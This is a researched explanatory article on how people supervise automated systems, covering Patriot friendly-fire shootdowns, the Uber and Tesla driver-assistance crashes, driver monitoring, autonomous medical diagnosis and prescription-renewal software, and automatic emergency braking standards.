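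"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if AI did cause the drop. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone could not explain their result, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months. That argument applies equally to skills lost through using AI. They suggest that the drop occurred because people who come to rely on the software are less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. If the cause was a lapse in attention, the drop should be easier to reverse than if the doctors had lost skill.

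Some evidence points in the other direction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in an endoscopy journal, discusses a study at a single centre where half of the examination rooms had the software from 2021 to 2023, and treats the results as a reassuring sign that doctors went on learning. That study was also observational. A randomised crossover trial, which Budzyń and colleagues call for, would give a much firmer answer than either study.

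### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, fires only when an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for over 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its view after Patriot fired on Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, it then reduced the crews' experience and training.

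During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it descended, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew on the ground saw a symbol showing such a missile heading straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an automatic identification request and received no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired.

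The RAF inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit didn't display. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.

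US Central Command's investigators found that nobody was negligent and that the crew had followed the rules in what it perceived as self-defence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew had a minute, much longer than the seconds in the driving example, and in that time they noticed the symbol, decided and acted. They misunderstood the situation because almost everything they knew came from the system that had made the mistake. The RAF inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so waiting could have saved the aircraft, although it would have killed the crew if the symbol had been right.

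According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, so this seems to be more a case of approving a wrong recommendation than of failing to use a veto. The second shootdown is a clearer example of the danger of letting software act by default.

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. In effect, a person now had to approve each launch rather than veto it. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the non-existent target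 and found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

The officer was in the loop in the strict sense, because nothing could happen without that order. Hawley says the officer either didn't know about the automatic setting or forgot it under pressure. If so, the order didn't work as a safeguard, because the officer didn't realise it was an approval.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had broken launch procedures. An Army board also concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

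The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put more weight on the conditions. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to one for every 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 targets that Patriots fired on. As in breast screening, even a low error rate makes a large share of alarms false when real cases are rare. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

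An Army briefing in July 2003 had already recommended running the system manually and urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In Patriot usage, an autonomous unit is usually one cut off from its headquarters, as the battery that shot down the Tornado largely was, so this advice concerned access to information as well as software.

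More human control also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, Patriots could fire only with specific authorisation from the Air Force. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

The Army later added incidents like these to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley still saw similar errors in tests of later software, especially when events didn't follow the script. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He is hardly neutral, because in 1992 he had warned the Army about using the automatic mode. But one of the Army's investigators told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened.

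### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

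The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 113 metres away. The software tracked her throughout but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It kept changing its classification of her, and detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

With the same braking as in the lorry example, the car needed about 29 metres to stop, so someone had to brake at least 1.4 seconds before impact. That left roughly four seconds after the first detection, enough for an attentive driver but not for one who has to look up and work out what is happening. The supervisor was looking down at her phone until about one second before impact, when the car could no longer stop in time. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

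The software could still have braked hard to reduce the speed of the impact, but Uber had designed it not to do so when a collision was unavoidable, and to rely on the supervisor instead. Uber had also switched off the car's original collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A second person would probably have noticed that the first was looking down.

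The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who trust a machine stop checking it. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, so the half-hour limit on vigilance doesn't explain this case well. But a supervisor who has watched a car handle the same streets many times has learned that looking away is usually harmless.

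Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber also made the car's original emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving. Both changes reduced what the supervisor had to do in the last few seconds, which is probably a more reliable fix than asking people to concentrate harder.

### Tesla's Autopilot

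Uber's supervisor was a trained employee on a test route, but Tesla gives a similar job to its customers. Autopilot, an SAE level 2 system, keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from traffic, while the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

In a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a car out of its lane and into a concrete barrier. The NTSB found that the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash.

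The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, examined 956 crashes in which drivers had reportedly been using Autopilot. It closed the investigation in April 2024 and linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to 13 fatal crashes. In more than half of the 109 crashes with enough detailed data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, which in many cases would have given an attentive driver time to respond. But crash records don't include the times drivers using Autopilot stepped in successfully, so they don't measure how reliable supervision is overall.

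In December 2023, during the investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla updated the software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for one of these crashes and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to pick up his phone. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. Tesla said it would appeal the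 verdict.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had driven through red lights and into the wrong lanes. A driver has very little time to veto such a mistake. A driver who waits to see whether the car will stop at a red light may find out too late to brake, but gains little from the automation by braking early every time.

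### How long drivers need

Researchers usually measure takeover time in simulators. The car drives itself, an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers record how long the driver takes to steer or brake. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 82 metres. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, but few drivers will have had that practice just before a real emergency.

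An average is a poor basis for a safety limit, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who were in no hurry needed about 2 to 26 seconds to take over from the automation. People take their time when nothing is urgent, so these times don't measure how slow the same drivers would be in an emergency, but the range suggests that a car should give much more warning than the average driver needs.

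A driver can also touch the wheel before understanding the situation. A short takeover time can mean the driver grabbed the wheel and swerved before checking the next lane.

### What driver monitoring achieves

Carmakers try to keep drivers ready by monitoring them. Older systems measure small forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. Newer ones use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives a warning, then a louder one, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the feature.

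Drivers can learn to satisfy the attention monitor without paying more attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, followed 14 people as they drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings and typically responded within about three seconds, often just by nudging the wheel. In 2024, the institute also rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

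Even a monitor that works perfectly addresses mainly the first step of the veto. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a car that drove almost faultlessly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) saw the object and still hit it, many because they expected the car to deal with it and did not realise that they needed to act.

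Monitoring drivers is still worthwhile, because a driver looking at a phone is unlikely to notice a hazard. It would probably have helped in the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, where the drivers were looking down. But it can't show whether a driver who is watching the road is ready to intervene.

### Level 3

At level 3 the driver may read or watch a film until an alarm signals them to take over. This removes the vigilance problem but makes the takeover harder, because the driver may know nothing about the traffic at that point.

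The United Nations rules for such systems give the driver more time to take over. After asking the driver to do so, the car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. At 95 km/h, it covers 264 metres in that time. If something happens too suddenly for ten seconds' notice, the car has to respond by itself. The driver is a backup for problems that develop slowly, much as Bainbridge recommended for industrial plants.

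Few drivers have used level 3. Honda leased about 100 cars with it in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and later in California and Nevada. The German version at first worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy motorway traffic, and Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. In January 2026, German press reports said that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive.

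Carmakers that want to go beyond Level 2 need a car that can handle every emergency for ten seconds and then stop safely if nobody responds. This is hard because such a car already does most of what a driver is there for. Level 2 is much cheaper to build because it leaves emergencies to the driver, who has to deal with them after long periods with nothing to do.

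## Medical decisions made without a clinician

People who watch a machine often step in too late, and people who approve its recommendations miss many of its errors. In a few areas of medicine, regulators have allowed software to decide without either kind of supervision. A clinician sees the patient only if the software's result calls for it.

The main danger is false reassurance, because nobody may notice that the software has cleared a sick patient until symptoms appear.

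### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Each year, more than 24,000 people in the United States lose some or all of their sight to this condition, called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

IDx-DR lets a general practice test for diabetic retinopathy without an eye specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician reviewing it. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review.

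A staff member at the practice takes four photographs, two of each eye. The software checks within seconds whether they show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If they aren't, the staff member tries again. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times. If the pictures are still too poor, the software reports insufficient quality and gives no diagnosis.

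If the pictures are usable, separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combines the findings and reports whether "more than mild" disease was detected. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist. US guidelines recommend that people with mild disease or none be checked again in a year.

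### The pivotal trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR at ten primary care practices in 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside company held the software and the results so the manufacturer couldn't alter them.

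The reference standard was stricter than an ordinary eye examination. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. Of the 900 people who enrolled, 819 had both a usable software result and a complete expert grading.

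| Software's answer | More than mild disease | Mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | **25** | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The software found 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The comparison is rough because the specialists examined different patients, but it suggests that a specialist might also have missed the cases the software missed.

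The researchers had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA. Both results exceeded these targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The formal test for success required only that the researchers rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

The figures also omit 73 people who completed the procedures. Forty of them had no complete expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software could not read the photographs of the other 33, ten of whom had more than mild disease. A clinic that treated an unreadable photograph as an all-clear would miss those ten. Sending all 33 people to a specialist would catch them, but 23 of the visits would be by people who did not have more than mild disease.

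The trial excluded anyone with blurred vision, persistent vision loss or floaters, and anyone who had been diagnosed with serious retinal disease or had received retinal treatment. The FDA also limited its authorisation to people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy.

### IDx-DR in use

Estimates of its accuracy since then depend heavily on what counts as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of diabetic retinopathy, a review, describes a Dutch study in which the software's sensitivity was 91% on one grading scale and 68% on another. The patients and software were the same, so the difference came from which cases each scale counted as disease. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* gives a narrower range for Dutch patients, 79% to 91%, again depending on the scale.

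In the first of these studies, the software identified only 62% to 64% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 37 out of 38 in the American trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a study at a German diabetes hospital, describes a version that grades disease as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the Dutch researchers used such a version, some of the patients it failed to grade as severe may still have been graded moderate and referred, though perhaps less urgently.

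A specialist might also notice other eye diseases, which IDx-DR isn't designed to find. In the American trial, the software gave a negative result to six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, though Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that only about two of the six had glaucoma. It also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 people with possible signs of macular degeneration. A patient who hears "not detected" may assume that their eyes are healthy and skip a full examination.

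The trial ended when the software produced a result, so it didn't measure how many patients later saw a specialist or kept their sight. This gap matters because the system is meant to reach people who miss eye appointments, and those who test positive are referred to one.

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. The manufacturer also contractually accepts liability for the software's diagnoses, which the review calls exceptional.

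### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the medical-imaging company Oxipit, reports normal chest X-rays on its own and leaves the rest for a radiologist. It was the first product to receive a European CE mark for this use, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The mark allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink in the European Union, but doesn't show how many hospitals let it report alone.

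Software of this kind signs off an X-ray only if its abnormality score is below a threshold. Developers set this threshold low to avoid missing disease. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which thresholds chosen for autonomous use gave sensitivity above 99% but specificity of only 28% to 67%, so 33% to 72% of normal X-rays still went to a radiologist.

The share of X-rays that leaves the queue is therefore roughly:

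share removed = share that are normal × specificity

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 evidence review, reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease. The table applies the formula to 1,000 X-rays at a sensitivity of 99%. The 50% row uses an invented figure for a hospital with sicker patients.

| Abnormal X-rays | Normal ones signed off (28% specificity) | Normal ones signed off (67% specificity) | Abnormal ones signed off by mistake |
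|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 277 | 663 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 224 | 536 | 2 |
| 50% | 140 | 335 | **5** |

The same software saves the most work and misses the fewest patients where disease is rare, so it suits routine screening better than a lung disease ward.

These figures also depend on what counts as "normal". An old scar or a healed rib may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old but still count as an abnormality. A looser definition leaves fewer such X-rays for the radiologist, but relies on the software to tell harmless changes from dangerous ones. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition, and want professional bodies or regulators to set one before hospitals use the software.

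Even a correct "normal" result can mislead. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan despite a clear X-ray. A radiologist who reads the doctor's request might recommend one, but software that analyses only the image can't. Some studies have also found that the software has lower sensitivity in ethnic minority patients, and its accuracy can change when a hospital replaces its scanners or serves a different population.

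Hospitals usually find errors in radiology reports by comparing radiologists' readings, which is impossible if no radiologist has read the image. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that software has classified as normal. This would also help trainees learn to recognise a healthy chest and experienced staff maintain that skill.

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a more cautious approach at a clinic in Singapore. Software sorts the X-rays, and the patient's doctor can act on a "normal" result straight away. Radiologists still report every image, with suspicious ones done the same day and the rest by the next day. This gives patients a faster answer but does not reduce the number of X-rays radiologists read.

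### Doctronic and prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the health technology company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

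The list of about 190 drugs includes statins, inhalers, contraceptives and antidepressants, but no injections. Some are riskier than the word "routine" suggests. Apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for more recent prescriptions. The software asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

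A Utah-licensed physician takes over if the database shows a different dose, if the answers conflict or raise a safety concern, or if the patient asks for a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can also refer it to a physician.

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Position of the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
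| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | In the loop |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, **afterwards** | Out of the loop |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Out of the loop |

The first phase is small for such a long list of drugs, with little more than one patient per drug on average. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if 250 cases produce no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. If there were still none after all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would fall to 0.24%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much better test.

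### Results from Utah

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

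At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and refer the other 280. The first physician would have held back about 65 of those renewals, and about 87 of the referrals would be unnecessary.

Another published figure for physician agreement with the renewals is 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second physician reviewed the cases the first had questioned, and that a renewal counted as appropriate if either approved it. As far as the article shows, nobody reviewed the renewals the first physician had accepted a second time, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. The 91% figure is the fairer estimate of how often a single physician would agree.

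Both figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known about it. Utah has since begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were authorising every renewal, so the lack of incidents is only weak evidence about how the software would perform alone. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, although news reports had described it as prescribing without doctors.

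### Objections to the pilot

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it.

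Doctronic replies in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, software that asks about side effects every time may be more thorough than usual practice, even if it falls short of the board's ideal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses the same comparison when considering whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. The agreement rates can't settle the dispute, because they don't show what the patients' usual doctors would have asked or done. A trial could settle it by randomly assigning patients to Doctronic or their usual doctor and then following their health.

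The physician who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic adds each renewal to the Surescripts database but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. A doctor who had planned to stop the drug at the next appointment would not get the renewal request that normally serves as a prompt.

Liability is only partly settled. Utah promised not to take licensing action over renewals that follow the agreement, either against Doctronic or a physician whose name is on a prescription only because the software needs one. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to a physician's standard. But Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes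 large changes to an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny.

Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, and in October 2026 it announced three more pilots. One, from Nolla Health, allows software to write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions, starting with lower-risk drugs, under clearer liability terms and with outside evaluators. These changes address several objections to the Doctronic agreement.

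### The position of regulators

American regulators have treated diagnosis and prescribing differently. The FDA authorised IDx-DR as a medical device after a trial with targets agreed in advance. When Doctronic launched, the agency took no position and told Politico the matter was outside its remit. By July it had signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), although federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilots depend partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

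In the European Union, both IDx-DR and ChestLink have CE marks, with ChestLink in a higher risk class. But Britain's radiation rules require a human operator to sign the final X-ray report, so a hospital that let ChestLink report alone would break the law. UK data protection law also lets patients refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, so hospitals would need to keep a radiologist available for anyone who opts out. Few patients seem to want autonomous AI. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported its autonomous use.

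### What made removal acceptable

The case for working without a clinician is strongest for IDx-DR. It performs one narrow task, experts can check its result against a recognised standard, a positive result leads to a specialist referral, and a named company accepts liability. The other two systems meet these conditions less fully.

| Condition | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
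| Narrow question | More than mild retinopathy? | Any abnormality in the chest? | Is it safe to continue this drug? |
| Measurable answer | Expert grading | Radiologists' readings, with no agreed "normal" | Agreement between physicians |
| Safe referral route | Eye specialist | Radiologist | Physician, at the request of the software, patient or pharmacist |
| Liable party | Manufacturer, by contract | Unsettled in the UK | Company has insurance; scholars dispute the terms |

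Referring patients to a clinician protects only those whom the software refers. For the rest, safety depends on how many sick people the software clears and how soon they are tested again. A missed case of slowly advancing retinopathy may be found at the next annual check, but a patient with a missed lung cancer may have no further X-ray planned.

Critics also object that referral just moves work to other clinicians. Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes use IDx-DR, 10% of them have more than mild disease, and the software performs as it did in the trial. It would send about 2,000 people to eye specialists, including roughly 800 flagged by mistake and 400 whose photographs were unreadable. Specialists would have 3,000 fewer people to examine each year if half of the 10,000 had previously gone annually, but 1,000 more if only one in ten had. Some of that extra work would be worthwhile, because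 some of the patients would have undiagnosed disease.

Automating the easy X-rays may leave radiologists reading difficult ones all day, which Nash and colleagues fear could increase fatigue and mistakes. A department that automates 40% of its X-ray readings may therefore save much less than 40% of its radiologists' effort.

Later patients may also differ from those in the trial. The people left out of IDx-DR's accuracy figures were older, and 48% of them had cloudy lenses or lenses that graders couldn't assess, compared with 10% of those included. A practice with many elderly patients will probably get more unreadable pictures. To find enough cases, the researchers had also recruited extra people with high blood sugar, 32% of whom had more than mild disease, compared with 19% of the other participants. In a practice where only 5% had it, about two-thirds of positive results would be wrong.

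## Vehicles that brake and drive by themselves

Cars brake by themselves because a crash may be a second away and the driver is too slow to prevent it. This is almost the opposite of the justification for medical software that clears patients, which is that a later test may still find a disease the software missed. The lack of time doesn't justify robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, because a person could do the driving. Their makers argue that software drives more safely.

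### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, a camera or both. Radar measures distance and closing speed, and a camera helps distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost. Software tracks each object, predicts whether its path will cross the car's, and calculates the time to collision, as a collision warning system does.

The system usually responds in stages. At 50 km/h, to use invented but plausible thresholds, it might sound a warning 2.5 seconds before a collision, brake gently at 1.5 seconds and brake fully at 0.9 seconds. Gentle braking takes off some speed, and the jolt may alert the driver. It also does less harm than full braking if the system brakes by mistake.

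A sudden obstacle leaves no time to respond in stages. Suppose a car rounds a bend at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and a stopped van is 20 metres ahead. Without braking, the car hits the van in 1.4 seconds, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react hits it before braking. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 12.1 metres to stop. That leaves 7.9 metres, which the car covers in 0.57 seconds, for the system to detect the van, decide to brake and build up brake pressure.

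| Full braking starts after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 15.8 m | Stops with 3.8 m to spare |
| **0.57 s** | **12.1 m** | **Just stops in time** |
| 1.0 s | 6.1 m | Hits the van at 35 km/h |
| 1.5 s (the driver) | None | Hits the van at 50 km/h |

Braking too late to avoid a collision still reduces the risk of serious injury to the people in both vehicles. A car travelling at 35 km/h has about half the kinetic energy of one travelling at 50 km/h.

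The faster a car is going, the earlier it has to brake:

latest time to brake = closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The last moment when braking can prevent the collision is 0.87 seconds before impact at 50 km/h, but 1.74 seconds before at 100 km/h. Moving a car two metres sideways takes roughly the same time at either speed. If that takes 0.9 seconds, a driver at 100 km/h can still steer around a van ahead after it is too late to stop. A system that brakes early enough to stop in time at high speed will therefore sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer.

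### Crashes prevented and false braking

Automatic braking prevents about 50% of crashes into the vehicle ahead, according to Waymo, whose safety page compares it with the company's robotaxis. Cicchino's 2017 study found the same reduction for cars with both a warning and automatic braking, about twice the effect of a warning alone. Such crashes are about a quarter of the total, so halving them prevents roughly one crash in eight.

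The results for pedestrians are weaker. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that cars with automatic pedestrian braking hit pedestrians 27% less often, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lights. About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark.

False braking is more dangerous than a false warning, because the driver behind may not expect it. If a car doing 100 km/h brakes to a halt for no reason, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes just as hard needs a gap of at least 42 metres.

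Most of the recent complaints come from truck drivers. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Drivers have blamed guardrails on bends and the shadows of overpasses. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy motorway after the brakes came on by mistake. Land Line belongs to a truckers' association that opposes requiring automatic emergency braking on trucks. The complaints also don't show how often false braking happens per mile.

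### Whether the driver can override it

In many cars, the driver can cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply, which the system treats as a sign that the driver is aware of the danger. Overriding the system can shorten unnecessary braking but rarely prevents it. If a driver takes one second to respond at 100 km/h, the car will already have slowed to about 71 km/h.

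An override also lets a driver cancel necessary braking, as happened in the Key Largo Tesla crash. The signal from the pedal is the same whether or not the driver meant to press it.

Drivers can often switch the system off before a journey too. The new US braking standard would stop carmakers from fitting a switch whose only function is to turn the system off. AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* notes that the standard gives law enforcement vehicles some flexibility.

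### The US braking standard

NHTSA issued that standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024. It covers new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out the main requirements:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
- It must brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).
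- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Almost all new light vehicles already have automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it has to work. Carmakers said the standard would raise prices and frustrate drivers, and their trade association sued in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025.

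On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for the automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The original dates apply until NHTSA adopts the change, although some news reports, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, described the extension as final.

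NHTSA says automatic emergency braking has progressed more slowly than the agency expected, and fears that carmakers may be unable to certify some models and so could not legally sell them. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the proposed delay unnecessary.

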